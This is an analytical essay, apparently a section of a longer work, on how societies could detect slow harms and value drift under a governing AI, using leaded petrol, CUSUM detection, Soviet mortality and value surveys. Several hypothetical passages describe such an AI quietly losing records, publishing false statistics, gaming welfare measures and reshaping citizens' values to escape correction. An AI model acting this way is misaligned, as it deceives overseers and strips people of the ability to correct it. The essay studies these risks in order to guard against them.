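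Mastroianni and Gilbert then looked at 107 questions about how people behave in the present, such as whether others had treated the respondent with respect the day before. About 4.5 million people answered them between 1965 and 2020, and the behavior they reported did not get worse over time. Mastroianni and Gilbert conclude that the decline is an illusion. People hear more bad than good about others, and bad memories lose their force faster than good ones, so the past seems better. As this explanation predicts, the illusion weakens, disappears or reverses when people judge those they know well or those who lived before they were born.

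A moving baseline could explain some of the same evidence. If manners slowly worsened and people's standards for respect fell at the same rate, they would keep reporting that others treated them with respect. Some of the survey questions are less affected because they ask about particular acts, such as how often the respondent had carried a stranger's belongings in the past year. Mastroianni and Gilbert also point to historical records suggesting that murder, slavery and conquest have become rarer in recent centuries. So their conclusion is probably right about morality in general, though the survey answers alone cannot rule out a slow decline in everyday manners.

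General complaints are weak evidence of how well a society is governed. If most people in every decade say that things are getting worse, they would say so whether the governing AI was good or bad. Officials who knew this might dismiss an accurate complaint about the loss of public debate as the usual nostalgia.

More specific questions seem to work better. Although most Americans thought morality was declining, 59 per cent said that the treatment of African Americans had improved, and 50 per cent said the same of gay people. So it would be more useful to ask older citizens whether the council used to vote on the school budget than whether public life used to be better. Researchers could check their answers against the council's minutes, if those still existed.

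### Who keeps the records

The best-known record of a forgotten loss comes from photographs of fish caught on day trips from Key West, Florida. The fishing boats hung their passengers' largest fish on a board at the dock to decide who had won a small cash prize and to attract customers. Charles Anderson photographed these displays from the 1950s to the 1980s. For *Documenting Loss of Large Trophy Fish from the Florida Keys*, McClenachan (2009) photographed the catches of the same two companies in 2007. The boards had not changed size, so she used them as a scale to measure the fish, 1,275 in all.

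The average trophy fish weighed 19.9 kilograms in the late 1950s and 2.3 kilograms in 2007. Regulators banned catching two large species of grouper in the 1990s, but trophies still became significantly smaller when species that fishers could no longer keep were excluded. Most of the decline came from small species replacing large ones. Practical Fishkeeping's *Old photographs show decline in predatory fish stocks* reports that the price of a fishing trip stayed the same after adjusting for inflation. Customers apparently did not think they were getting less for their money, though some may have cared more about the boat ride than the fish.

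Even these photographs start after the declines had begun. Practical Fishkeeping reports that reef sharks had been declining since the 1930s and 1940s, and that commercial boats had fished for large groupers since the 1880s. Newspaper reports from 1923 onwards show that the largest goliath groupers caught in the Florida Keys were already getting smaller before 1950. *Past marine fauna of the Gulf of California* (Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues, 2006) draws on early travellers' reports, and suggests that managers should review such accounts before deciding how to run a fishery today.

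McClenachan found Anderson's pictures in the county library, according to Scripps Institution of Oceanography's *Historical Photographs Expose Decline in Florida's Reef Fish, New Scripps Study Finds*. Anderson had not taken them to measure the reef, so he had no reason to make the fish look larger or smaller than in other years. Records made for other purposes are hard to falsify in advance, because nobody knows what later researchers will ask.

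A governing AI that ran the library, the search engine and the newspaper archive could let records of the past disappear without forging anything. If it digitised the documents readers asked for most, and readers had lost interest in old council minutes, the minutes would stay in a storeroom until somebody threw them out. Citizens could guard against this by keeping dated copies in other countries. They could also publish a digital fingerprint of each document, a short code computed from its contents that would almost certainly change if anyone altered a word. A fingerprint can reveal tampering but cannot restore a lost document or show what the archivists never collected.

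Records also don't help if officials ignore them. Records show that the Dogger Bank, a protected area in the North Sea, has changed enormously since the early nineteenth century. A British government adviser on conservation nevertheless set the area's restoration goals in 2012 using data from only the previous ten years, as *A shifting baseline theory of debates over potential lynx and wolf reintroductions* recounts. Engineers could build the same mistake into a governing AI by training it mostly on recent data, so that it treated the results of its own rule as normal.

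Telling people about the past once may not be enough. Soga and Gaston note that the effect of such information is often limited and short-lived. A law could instead require officials to print every public statistic next to its value in the year before the AI took power. In the moving-baseline model, the official report in year 50 would then show a loss of 39 per cent instead of 5. But the law's drafters would have to decide what to count before they knew what the society would lose, and they would probably leave out something that mattered. To learn about that loss, later citizens would depend on records that somebody had happened to keep for another reason, as Anderson did.

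## Slow harms, fast decisions and the cost of late detection

A society that judges by a moving baseline may never act on a slow loss. When people do recognise a harm, the damage already done depends partly on the detection delay, the time from the start of the harm to its recognition. As a rough rule, total damage is the yearly rate of harm multiplied by the sum of the detection delay and the time needed to reverse course. A policy that makes 1,000 people ill each year, goes unrecognised for ten years and takes five more to undo will make about 15,000 people ill.

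Some harms appear long after their cause. Asbestos usually causes cancer decades after people breathe in the fibres, so even a perfect count of cancers would reveal the harm a generation late.

### A century of leaded petrol

In December 1921, researchers at General Motors in Dayton, Ohio, found that a few grams of tetraethyl lead in a gallon of petrol stopped engines from "knocking", a fault that limited their power. Enough lead to treat a gallon cost about a penny.

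The first warnings about leaded gasoline came before it went on sale in February 1923. Rosner and Markowitz (1985), in *A 'Gift of God'?*, recount that the chemist William Mansfield Clark wrote to the US Public Health Service in October 1922, predicting that lead dust would hang in the air over busy streets. One official there wanted experiments, but the director of the division that would have done them objected that they might take a year and that ordinary use would show whether there was a risk. When the Surgeon General asked the manufacturers about the risk, Thomas Midgley of General Motors replied that the companies had considered the question seriously but had no experimental data.

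In October 1924, workers making the lead additive for petrol at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey began to hallucinate and convulse. Five of the 49 died, and most of the others fell seriously ill. *Ethyl lead gas history* (Kovarik, 2005) puts the number of deaths at seven. New York City, Philadelphia and other places banned leaded petrol. The companies blamed careless workers and said that the diluted product was safe for drivers. They also pointed to a reassuring study by the US Bureau of Mines. General Motors had paid for the study, and the contract gave the Ethyl Corporation, the companies' joint venture, a veto over what the Bureau published.

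Industry and its critics met at a government conference in May 1925. A representative of Ethyl called the additive an "apparent gift of God", and the companies insisted they had no substitute. Kovarik shows that their researchers had been discussing alternatives for years, including blends of petrol with alcohol or benzene. The Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that conditions would worsen "so gradually" that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed. Mielke (2018), in *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*, quotes Henderson's estimate that 999 out of 1,000 doctors would fail to recognise mild poisoning from inhaled lead.

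Ethyl suspended sales while a panel of medical experts investigated. The panel studied 252 men, mostly drivers and garage workers, and reported after seven months that it saw no good grounds for a ban. It added that longer exposure might still cause chronic disease, and urged Congress to pay for further research. Ethyl paid for it instead, and its medical director, Robert Kehoe, led the work. For four decades he taught that lead in the body was natural, and harmless below a certain level.

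The challenge came from a geochemist, Clair Patterson, who found lead contaminating his samples while he was trying to measure the age of the Earth. In 1965 he reported that the air of the northern hemisphere held about 1,000 times the natural amount of lead. Kehoe had based his idea of a normal body on people who were already polluted, another case of a baseline that had moved. Earlier researchers could hardly have found this out because, as Mielke notes, nobody could measure small enough quantities of lead before the 1940s.

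Convincing evidence that low exposure to lead reduces children's IQ did not appear until 1979, according to *Human Health Risks from Low-Level Environmental Exposures*. By then, researchers in the United States had almost no unexposed children for comparison. *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* reports that, in a survey from 1976 to 1980, 99.8 per cent of young children had more than 5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood. American officials now intervene at 3.5 micrograms per decilitre.

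The US government started to act before that evidence arrived. When the Environmental Protection Agency proposed limits on health grounds in 1972, the official in charge struggled to find scientists who would support them in public, according to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation*. It helped that carmakers needed catalytic converters to meet new limits on other exhaust gases, because lead ruins converters. In 1976 a federal appeals court ruled that the agency did not have to prove actual harm before regulating. American petrol contained an average of 2.2 grams of lead a gallon in 1973. In 1986 the limit became 0.1 grams, and a ban for road vehicles followed in 1996. Average blood lead in children under six fell from 16.5 to 3.6 micrograms per decilitre over about twenty years.

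Other countries took longer to phase out leaded petrol. *Era of leaded petrol over*, a 2021 press release from the United Nations Environment Programme, reports that 117 countries still used it in 2002 and that Algeria, the last, stopped selling it in July 2021. That same year, Hollingsworth and Rudik published *The Effect of Leaded Gasoline on Elderly Mortality*, which presents what they describe as the first causal estimates linking leaded petrol to adult deaths.

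*Childhood Lead‐Exposure Prevention Through Predictive Mapping of At‐Risk Housing Nationwide* reports a calculation by McFarland and colleagues that childhood lead exposure lowered the combined IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by about 824 million points, or roughly two and a half each. UNEP says that ending leaded petrol prevents more than 1.2 million early deaths a year and saves the world economy 2.45 trillion dollars. These are all model estimates, and the dollar figure is the least certain. Dawn's *Leaded petrol runs out of gas, century after first warnings* traces it to a 2010 study that counted savings from lower crime, which is hard to attribute to lead.

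If recognition came between 1965 and 1979, the detection delay was between 40 and 55 years. The rate of harm also rose during that time. American use of lead in petrol peaked in 1973 at about 200,000 tons a year, so a year of delay in 1970 did far more damage than one in 1925.

### How long a faint signal takes to find

Statisticians have worked out how short a detection delay can be. In the standard problem, quickest change detection, readings arrive one at a time and their average shifts at some unknown moment. The aim is to detect the shift quickly without raising too many false alarms. E. S. Page proposed the cumulative sum (CUSUM) method in 1954, and Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that when false alarms are very rare, no method has a much shorter worst-case delay than CUSUM. *Robust Quickest Correlation Change Detection in High-Dimensional Random Vectors* (2024) summarises this history.

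CUSUM keeps a running score. Suppose officials run a yearly survey of how many people feel wronged by their government, and want to catch a rise of d standard deviations. A reading that is x standard deviations above normal adds d × (x − d/2) to the score, which resets to zero whenever it would become negative. Before the rise, x averages 0, so each reading lowers the score by d²/2 on average. After the rise, x averages d, so each reading adds d²/2 on average. The alarm sounds when the score reaches ln(g), where g is the average number of readings officials will accept between false alarms. The expected delay is therefore about 2 ln(g)/d² readings.

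When g is 1,000, ln(g) is about 6.9. A shift of 0.5 adds 0.125 per reading, so the alarm sounds after about 55 readings. A shift of 0.1 adds only 0.005 per reading, so the alarm sounds after about 1,400 readings, 25 times as many.

The formula is accurate only when false alarms are extremely rare, and at g = 1,000 it overestimates the delay in detecting faint shifts. An alarm that went off at random once every 1,000 readings would take about 1,000 readings on average to sound after a shift, so the best method cannot need the 1,400 the formula gives. A closer approximation gives about 30 readings for the larger shift and 240 for the smaller one, which a yearly survey would take over two centuries to reveal. These figures also assume that officials know how big a shift to look for and that the readings are independent.

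### When the signal fades

The calculations so far assume that a shift stays the same size, but in the earlier toy model complaint fades as people adopt the AI's values. Suppose that a shift of 0.5 standard deviations fades at the toy model's faster rate of about 10 per cent a year (k = 0.1). The evidence in each reading depends on the square of the shift, so it fades about twice as fast. The evidence from a yearly survey then adds up to at most 0.125 / (1 − e^(−0.2)), or about 0.7, however many years the survey runs. The alarm needs 6.9, so it would sound only by luck.

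Monthly surveys collect more evidence before the signal disappears, about 7.6 in total. The score should reach 6.9 after about 12 years. It would take less than five years if the signal did not fade.

This approximate calculation overstates the advantage of monthly surveys in two ways. It assumes each monthly survey is independent and as precise as the yearly one, though twelve surveys of the same public mood probably contain less than twelve times the information. It also allows a false alarm every 1,000 months, or 83 years, instead of every 1,000 years. To keep the longer interval, officials would need a score of 9.4, which weekly surveys would reach but monthly ones would not.

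Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli (2021), in *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations*, work out more generally which changing signals a detector can find. Their guarantee holds if the evidence per reading declines slowly enough. It fails if the hundredth reading carries only a hundredth as much evidence as the first, the thousandth a thousandth, and so on. It also fails if the evidence declines by a steady percentage, because that decline is eventually faster. When the signal grows, as in a new wave of an epidemic, the evidence accumulates faster and faster.

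At this rate of fading, half of all the evidence that will ever exist arrives in the first three and a half years. A society that waited 20 years to review its governing AI would start after about 98 per cent of the evidence had gone.

### What a faster ruler changes

Suppose a ministry makes 100 planning decisions a year that give too much weight to public calm, and then an AI replaces it and makes 10,000. If the error shows only through something that happens at human speed, such as children growing up, it takes just as long to detect under the AI. Over a 12-year delay, the AI would make 120,000 flawed decisions, compared with the ministry's 1,200. Reversing them would also take longer, because later decisions build on earlier ones. Officials who wanted to reopen a closed town hall might find that the AI had since sold the building and moved the bus routes.

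One objection is that a fast AI could also measure and repair faster. The CUSUM formula gives the detection delay in readings. If every decision produced a reading, a government that decided 100 times as often would get its 55 readings 100 times sooner, and it would make about 55 decisions based on the error at either speed.

Something like this may already be possible for errors inside AI systems. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies Lorden's bound to the moment when a language model starts making things up. It estimates that each token, a word or piece of a word, carries about 3.5 units of evidence. At one false alarm per 100 tokens, a detector needs ln(100), or about 4.6, units, so the theoretical minimum delay is about 1.3 tokens. A real detector may be slower, and the result depends on someone being able to say which statements are false.

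The reply works for harms that appear at once, that people agree are errors, and that a government can undo. If an AI underpaid a million pensions, it could probably find the mistake in days and pay the difference. The reply works only partly for leaded petrol. Blood lead responds quickly to policy. In Shanghai, the share of children with more than 10 micrograms per decilitre fell from 57.8 per cent in 1997, when the city began phasing out leaded petrol, to 25.7 per cent a year later, according to *Important steps to improve translation from medical research to health policy*. A well-equipped AI could have found the exposure within months. But the effect on learning takes years to appear, no government can restore lost IQ points, and the lead that cars left in city soil still reaches children.

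More frequent monitoring works worst for value errors, because the AI also changes the people being surveyed. If the AI persuaded people ten times as fast and officials surveyed them ten times as often, the signal would fade by the same amount between surveys, and the evidence would still add up to only 0.7. Faster repair would not help either, because the AI would not count the result of its error as a harm.

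### Limits on pace, and what waiting costs

A society could limit how fast its governing AI acts, such as by capping the number of major changes each year or requiring decisions to lapse unless someone renews them. But such limits can fail. In 1925, the United States halted production of leaded petrol for over nine months, but the panel had seven months to look for a disease that might take decades to develop, and the companies treated its interim answer as final. A pause helps only if it lasts about as long as the harm takes to appear and someone is measuring the right thing in the meantime.

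Staged introduction, which means starting a policy in a few places and extending it later, keeps some people unexposed for comparison. American lead researchers had no unexposed group by the 1970s. New York City's ban on leaded petrol lasted over three years and could have provided a comparison if anyone had been able to measure small differences in lead at the time.

A small trial can do as much total harm as a national launch if officials detect the harm by counting cases. A region with a tenth of the people has about a tenth of the harm each year, but it also produces about a tenth of the evidence, so detection takes about ten times as long. The trial does reduce the harm done before there are any cases to count. If the first illnesses appear after 20 years, a national launch exposes everyone for those 20 years, while the trial exposes only a tenth of them. Starting with a trial is therefore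 most valuable for slow harms, which impatient officials are least likely to wait for.

Delaying a good policy out of caution also prolongs the harm it would prevent. The Chinese government phased out leaded petrol in Shanghai first and did not ban it nationwide until July 2000, so many children elsewhere kept breathing lead for up to three more years.

Whether to wait depends on how long the damage would continue after officials stopped the policy. Suppose a policy has a 90 per cent chance of doing 1 unit of good a year and a 10 per cent chance of doing 5 units of harm a year, and officials need ten years to find out which. Launching it nationally risks an expected 5 units of harm (0.1 × 5 × 10), while waiting gives up an expected 9 units of good (0.9 × 1 × 10), so they should launch. But if the harm would continue for 20 years after they stopped, the expected harm rises to 15 units (0.1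 × 5 × 30) and they should wait. Waiting also gives up less good if there is a decent alternative, which is why it mattered so much in 1925 that the companies denied having one.

A rule that delays a governing AI's decisions would need exceptions for emergencies, since a slow response to an epidemic could kill people. If the AI decided what counts as an emergency, it could avoid the delay, so that decision would have to belong to people or courts outside its control.

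## Welfare measures that do not rest on approval

Blood tests revealed the harm that leaded petrol did to children who had not complained about it. The lead was in their blood whatever they or their parents thought of the government. The economist Amartya Sen and others have argued for judging societies by facts of this kind, such as how long people live and whether they have enough to eat, because people who live badly for years may stop minding.

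### Wants that shrink to fit

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster compared adaptive preference to the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox changes its mind without choosing to or noticing, unlike someone who deliberately tries to want less.

Suppose a woman wants ten things and gets four of them, so 40 per cent of her wants are satisfied. After some years she stops wanting five of the other six. She now gets four of the five things she wants, or 80 per cent, though nothing in her life has improved.

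*Gender and Cooperative Conflicts* (Sen, 1987) describes this adjustment as a way for deprived people to spare themselves disappointment. It also helps preserve the arrangements that deprive them, because inequalities often survive "by making allies out of the deprived". Sen prefers to ask what people are able to do or be, including whether they can eat properly, avoid preventable illness, read and write, and take part in the life of their community.

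Sen's best-known evidence comes from Bengal. In 1944, the year after a great famine, the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health asked people near Calcutta about their health. Nearly half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with about 2.5 per cent of the widows. But Sen reports that studies that did not rely on people's opinions of their own health found that women and girls in India and Bangladesh tended to have worse nutrition, medical care and death rates than men and boys. Those studies covered women in general, so they do not prove that the widows near Calcutta were ill. Still, it is hard to believe that the widowers were almost 20 times as likely to be unwell.

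Even a head count can reveal this kind of deprivation. India had about 93 women for every 100 men in the 1980s, while Africa had 102. Sen calculated that India would have had about 30 million more women with Africa's ratio.

Death counts can still mislead if the survey sample is biased. After the Bengal famine, a survey asked people who came for free cooked food which of their relatives had died. Their answers suggested that the famine had killed more men than women, but more complete data showed roughly the same balance of male and female deaths as in normal years. Sen's explanation is that women were over-represented in the food queues, and a woman's closest relatives include more men than a man's do because they include her husband.

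### Which measures depend on opinion

The measures usually proposed for judging a ruler without asking people whether they approve are deaths, height, illness, literacy, suicide and emigration. Each can miss harm in a different way.

| Measure | How it can miss a harm |
|---|---|
| Deaths | The ruler may keep the registers |
| Adult height | It reflects conditions in childhood, so it reveals them up to 20 years late |
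| Illness | Patient numbers leave out people who think they are well |
| Literacy | The ruler may set the test, and choose what people read |
| Suicide | Officials can record another cause of death |
| Emigration | The border may be closed, or people may no longer want to leave |

Emigration depends on opinion more than the other measures do, since people leave when they think life would be better elsewhere. If a governing AI's schools taught people to be content, emigration would fall along with complaints. Its great advantage is that the countries people move to can count them as well. Deaths do not depend on anyone's opinion, but usually only one government counts them.

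### Soviet deaths in the 1970s

Outsiders have used death rates to find out what a government was hiding, most famously in the Soviet Union. The country's early record was good. In 1981 Nicholas Eberstadt, an American scholar of population, wrote in The New York Review of Books that life expectancy had risen from perhaps 30 years in 1897 to 68.7 by the late 1950s. By 1960 infant mortality was lower than in Italy or Austria, and people in Soviet Central Asia lived about 15 years longer than Iranians.

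Then the trend reversed. Reported infant mortality rose by more than a third between 1970 and 1975, and the government then stopped publishing the figure. According to the CIA's *Notes on "Some Causes of Rising Mortality in the USSR"* (1982), the government also withheld life expectancy, death rates by age and the age figures from the 1979 census, probably out of embarrassment. The agency estimated that men's life expectancy had fallen from 66 in 1965 to 62 in 1980, while women's had stayed at about 74.

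In 1976, Emmanuel Todd, a French historian and demographer, used rising infant mortality to argue that the Soviet system was decaying and would collapse. *Rising infant mortality in the U.S.S.R. in the 1970's* (Davis and Feshbach, 1980), a report for the US Census Bureau, traced the trend in detail using data released by the Soviet authorities themselves. It attributed the rise to causes including heavy drinking by mothers, repeated abortions, influenza and poor medical care.

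Eberstadt went further and suggested that the Soviet leaders had decided to economise on health. One set of estimates put health spending at 9.8 per cent of national output in 1955 and 7.5 per cent in 1977. He thought people judged the regime by the food on their plates, so its leaders protected food and cut a service whose decline few would notice or complain about. This is a guess about motives, but if he was right, trying to avoid complaints led the government to the more deadly choice.

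The infant figures are weaker evidence than they first seemed. *Infant Mortality in the Soviet Union* argues that the rise after 1971 may have come largely from better registration, because under Soviet definitions small improvements in record-keeping could change the rate substantially. A Soviet planning official gave the same explanation in 1981 and pointed to Central Asia, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Soviet Union notes rise in its infant mortality*. In an article that the CIA assessed, an émigré demographer writing as Maksudov recalculated the rate, assuming that Central Asia and the Caucasus had left about 30 per cent of infant deaths unrecorded in the early 1970s. This reduced the rise to between 10 and 15 per cent. Todd may therefore have been right about the Soviet Union partly because record-keeping changed.

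Even on Maksudov's figures, Soviet infant mortality had stopped falling while it kept falling in almost every other country. In 1986 the Soviet Union began publishing the rates again, and they showed 24.7 deaths per 1,000 births in 1970, 27.3 in 1980 and 26 in 1985, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986).

The deaths of middle-aged men are better evidence than infant deaths, because it is harder to leave a grown man out of the registers than a baby who lived for a day. Critics disputed how widely death rates had risen. A letter to The New York Review of Books pointed out that in the 1970s, apart from infants, only people aged 40 to 59 had become significantly more likely to die. But Russian and French demographers who later collected several decades of records dated the decline in health to the early 1960s, according to the Population Reference Bureau. So the outsiders had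 found a real reversal years before the government admitted it.

They were less successful in explaining it. The CIA thought that medicine and diet had on the whole improved, and attributed almost all of the increase in deaths to heart disease, which it linked to fatty food, smoking and drink. The letter's author thought that people drank more because they had more money to spend. If so, some of the extra deaths came from people getting more of what they wanted, and a survey of their satisfaction would have missed this harm.

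The gap in publication was a warning, which a governing AI could avoid giving by publishing plausible false figures instead. Height data would be harder to fake, because people can be measured again. *Reassessing the Standard of Living in the Soviet Union* (Brainerd, 2006) used measurements of Soviet children, along with archived infant death rates, to check whether decades of reported economic growth had made people better off.

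### Checking a dictator's growth figures from space

Satellites provide a similar check on economic statistics. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, compared the growth in gross domestic product (GDP) that governments reported with the growth in their countries' night-time light. The data covered 184 countries from 1992 to 2013. For the same increase in light, autocracies reported more GDP growth than democracies did.

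Martinez estimated that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35 per cent, so a true rate of 2 per cent would be reported as 2.7 per cent. Over 20 years, an economy growing at 2 per cent expands by 49 per cent, but its government would report 70 per cent.

The estimate assumes that light and output have the same relationship under both kinds of government unless someone exaggerates the output figures. The gap remained when Martinez allowed for differences in economic structure and development, and it was wider when governments had more reason to exaggerate. An earlier draft (Martinez 2017) gave years of low growth and the run-up to elections as examples. Other economists let the relationship between light and output vary by country and got much smaller estimates, so the direction of the gap is more certain than its size.

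Martinez told the University of Chicago Harris School of Public Policy (2022) that autocracies exaggerated public investment and government consumption but not figures that others could check, such as international trade. A society that wanted accurate figures from a governing AI should therefore choose measures that others also record, as trading partners record imports.

### When the measure becomes a target

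Night lights were not a target for the autocrats Martinez studied, but if a constitution judged a governing AI by them, the AI could raise its score by leaving the street lamps on. Goodhart's law, which the economist Charles Goodhart proposed in 1975, holds that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. Campbell's law, from the psychologist Donald Campbell, adds that the more a society relies on a number for its decisions, the more people will corrupt both the number and the work it measures, as Soviet factory managers had done for decades.

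A small lie can noticeably improve infant mortality figures. Suppose that 25 of every 1,000 babies die, and that hospitals start recording five of them, who lived for only a few minutes, as stillborn. The rate falls by about a fifth, to 20 deaths among 995 births, without saving anyone. Honestly recording deaths that were previously missed raises the rate. If better registration caused much of the Soviet rise in infant mortality, a ruler judged on that measure would have scored better by leaving those deaths uncounted.

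An AI that controls hospitals, registries and the census could do all of this more smoothly than any official. Outsiders could guard against it by directly examining a random sample of people, provided the AI had no say in who was chosen.

Even if the numbers are accurate, a ruler judged by a list has a reason to neglect whatever is not on it. If Eberstadt was right, Soviet leaders protected food and let health decline because people complained about food. An AI scored on health would have a reason to protect health instead, and could cut anything that does not affect it. Adding more items helps only if somebody can think of them and measure them.

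The list also reflects its authors' values. Sen says that people's abilities have no common unit, so someone has to decide how much a year of life is worth compared with a say in local affairs. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum's list of essential capabilities includes control over one's political environment as well as health. Citizens whom a governing AI had taught to regard politics as a nuisance would probably find her list odd, and might delete that item if they were free to. But if they couldn't revise the list, the society would be stuck with its founders' values.

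### Healthy, long-lived and unfree

A country's people could be tall, well read and rarely ill, and live to 90, but be unable to choose their rulers or publish criticism of them. The Soviet Union of 1960 roughly resembled such a country. A ranking based only on infant deaths would have put it above Italy, which was a democracy. Emigration figures would not have corrected the ranking, because the Soviet government let few people leave.

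If a governing AI gives public calm slightly too much weight, the error could improve the country's welfare measures. Fewer demonstrations would mean fewer injuries, and people who argued less might sleep better. Officials reading the figures would see no reason to correct the AI and some reason to encourage it.

The AI's competence could also hide errors that do shorten lives. Suppose its medical research adds five years to life expectancy while its mistaken priorities take one away. People would live four years longer than before, and nobody would notice the lost year unless they knew what an AI with better priorities would have achieved. Soviet deaths stood out partly because other countries' death rates were falling at the same time.

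### Training an AI on outcomes

Engineers could use the same measures to train an AI as well as to judge how it governs. In *Position*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue that engineers should stop aligning AI to people's combined preferences, which often reward flattery and can keep bad customs going. They would train AI for competence and judge it by results, such as whether a medical recommendation produces health. Results, unlike human raters, "cannot be flattered". They would also require the AI to be factually accurate, honest and lawful in pursuing those results.

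The honesty constraint guards against what Kazeev and Phan call the paternalism loophole, the danger that an AI rewarded for results would discover that lies can be good for people. For example, a patient may take a drug more reliably after hearing its benefits exaggerated. Kazeev and Phan therefore forbid such lies outright, however good the result. The AI may still choose its framing and emphasis, as an honest doctor does.

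Honesty doesn't fully answer the charge of paternalism. People can ignore a chatbot's truthful advice to drink less, but they can't ignore a governing AI's ban on vodka. Such a ban might have saved many Soviet men, many of whom would have hated it. A related objection is that preferences have a democratic legitimacy that principles lack. Kazeev and Phan correctly reply that majorities have often endorsed discrimination, but this shows only that voters can be wrong, not who should overrule them.

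Their proposal also leaves the hardest cases unresolved. They say that the user's goal determines which result counts, and that where goals conflict and no outside benchmark can decide, AI should adapt to people's differing values. How much a society should value calm over argument seems to be such a question, but a governing AI would have educated the people whose values are supposed to settle it. The three constraints would not help much, because an AI could tell the truth with a soothing emphasis and uniformly apply laws it had written itself. Kazeev and Phan, however, are writing mainly about AI assistants, whose users learn their values elsewhere.

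### Errors of the body and errors of value

Welfare measures have a clear advantage over complaints because physical harm does not shrink when people stop minding it. In the earlier example of the fading signal, a yearly survey of complaints would almost never set off the alarm. A death rate that shifted by the same amount and stayed there would set it off only after about 55 years, but it would do so even if every citizen had come to approve of the AI.

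These measures could reveal that a governing AI had starved people, poisoned them or neglected their illnesses, as long as someone outside its control did the counting and there was another country to compare with. They could also reveal an error that caused harm indirectly, for instance by making people so lonely that they drank themselves to death.

Physical measures of welfare could not detect an AI that kept its citizens healthy while teaching them not to want a referendum. Widows who say they are well may be underweight, and a doctor can find this out by weighing them. But no physical examination would show that a citizen or her grandmother used to care about governing herself. To find that out, researchers would need a record of what people valued before the AI began to teach them.

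## Measuring value change and tracing it to AI

For decades, researchers have recorded what people value, though never with a governing AI in mind. The largest collection is the World Values Survey, which began in 1981 and has conducted national surveys in over 120 countries, according to the Center for Political Studies' *WVS World Values Survey*. Records like these can show that a population's values have changed, but it is much harder to show that an AI changed them.

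### What the questions look like

The World Values Survey mostly uses direct questions, such as whether most people can be trusted or you need to be very careful in dealing with them. In their chatbot trial, Rahman and colleagues used a less direct questionnaire by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, in which people rate how similar they are to, say, someone who thinks it is important to form their own views. Few people will say they want power, but more will admit to being like someone who enjoys being in charge.

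Researchers subtract each person's average rating, so the scores don't change when all of a person's ratings rise or fall equally. Someone who rates independence 5 and security 3 scores +1 and −1. If she later cares less about both and rates them 4 and 2, her scores are still +1 and −1. An AI that slowly made people care less about everything, by the same amount, would not change these scores.

Translation can create differences in answers that look like differences in values. "Most people" may suggest strangers in one language and neighbours in another. Survey teams often have a second translator turn each question back into the original language, and they test whether answers to related questions correlate in the same way everywhere.

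Meanings also change within one language. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, give an example from the General Social Survey, which has questioned American adults since 1972. Its question about confidence in the leaders of the executive branch kept the same wording, but people interviewed before and after a new president took office in 2009 were judging different leaders. Under a governing AI, schools might teach that a democracy is a country whose ruler consults people. Citizens could then rate democracy as highly as their grandparents did but mean something else by it.

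Survey teams also drop questions that no longer divide people. In 1972 over 40 per cent of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage, but three decades later so few did that the General Social Survey dropped the question. That was reasonable, but if a society's wish for referendums faded in the same way, researchers might stop asking about it too.

### Age, period and cohort

Suppose yearly surveys show support for contested elections falling by one point a year, with equal support across age groups in any given year. Something could be lowering everyone's support each year. The figures would be identical if each person lost a point with every year of age and people born each year started adult life one point below those born the year before.

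More data cannot separate these explanations, because a person's birth year is always the survey year minus their age. Researchers call the three possible influences age, period (the year of the survey) and cohort (the year of birth). If the score is a × age + p × period + c × cohort, they can add any number to a and c, subtract it from p, and get the same predictions. To choose between the explanations, they must make an assumption, such as that ageing has no effect on the answer.

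The problem affects only steady trends. If support fell five points in a single year at every age, ageing could not explain it. Researchers look for sudden changes like this when they study the release of a new AI system.

Panel data, which come from interviewing the same people repeatedly, show whether individuals change, but they don't remove the ambiguity, because everyone in a panel gets a year older each year. Kiley and Vaisey used 183 questions that Americans had answered three times over four years, in panels running from 2006 to 2014. If people change their views permanently, their second answer should predict their third better than their first does. If they waver around settled views, the first two answers should predict the third equally well.

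One question was whether a woman pregnant through rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all 257 had only been wavering, about 129 would have kept the new answer at the third interview, but 147 did. So about 18 people, less than 1 per cent of the sample, seem to have changed their minds lastingly. This share was below 1 per cent for most questions and never above 5 per cent. About 40 per cent of the questions showed no sign of lasting change.

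All six questions about gay rights were exceptions and showed some lasting change, at a time when leading politicians were changing their positions on gay marriage. Views on legalising marijuana moved mostly because younger people replaced older ones. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) cites evidence from longer panels that people's values change after major life transitions, which a four-year panel could easily miss.

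Kiley and Vaisey's method cannot detect a shift that moves everybody in the same direction by the same amount, which is roughly what a governing AI might cause. A comparison of averages would show such a shift. The method also cannot measure how schools affect values, because the youngest people in the panels were 18.

If adults rarely change their values, an AI that ran the schools would change a country's values mainly as its pupils grew up. Suppose new adults' values differ from older adults' by 0.2 standard deviations, the upper end of the typical effect of China's textbooks, and 2% of adults are new each year. The national average would then move by 0.004 standard deviations a year and take over 12 years to move by 0.05. In surveys, this would look like ordinary generational change.

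### Linking a change to its cause

The clearest evidence comes from comparing people who were exposed to an influence with similar people who were not. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 496 people each played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. For each thing pictured, the chatbot used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup", chosen at random. Participants then described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58 per cent of the time and the alternative 23 per cent of the time. Only 15 people had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary.

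Governments rarely assign policies at random, but when they introduce one in some regions before others, as China did with its textbooks, researchers can compare the regions that have it with those that do not yet have it. The comparison assumes that the regions would otherwise have changed in parallel, which may be false if officials start with the most enthusiastic ones. It is also no longer possible once every region has the policy.

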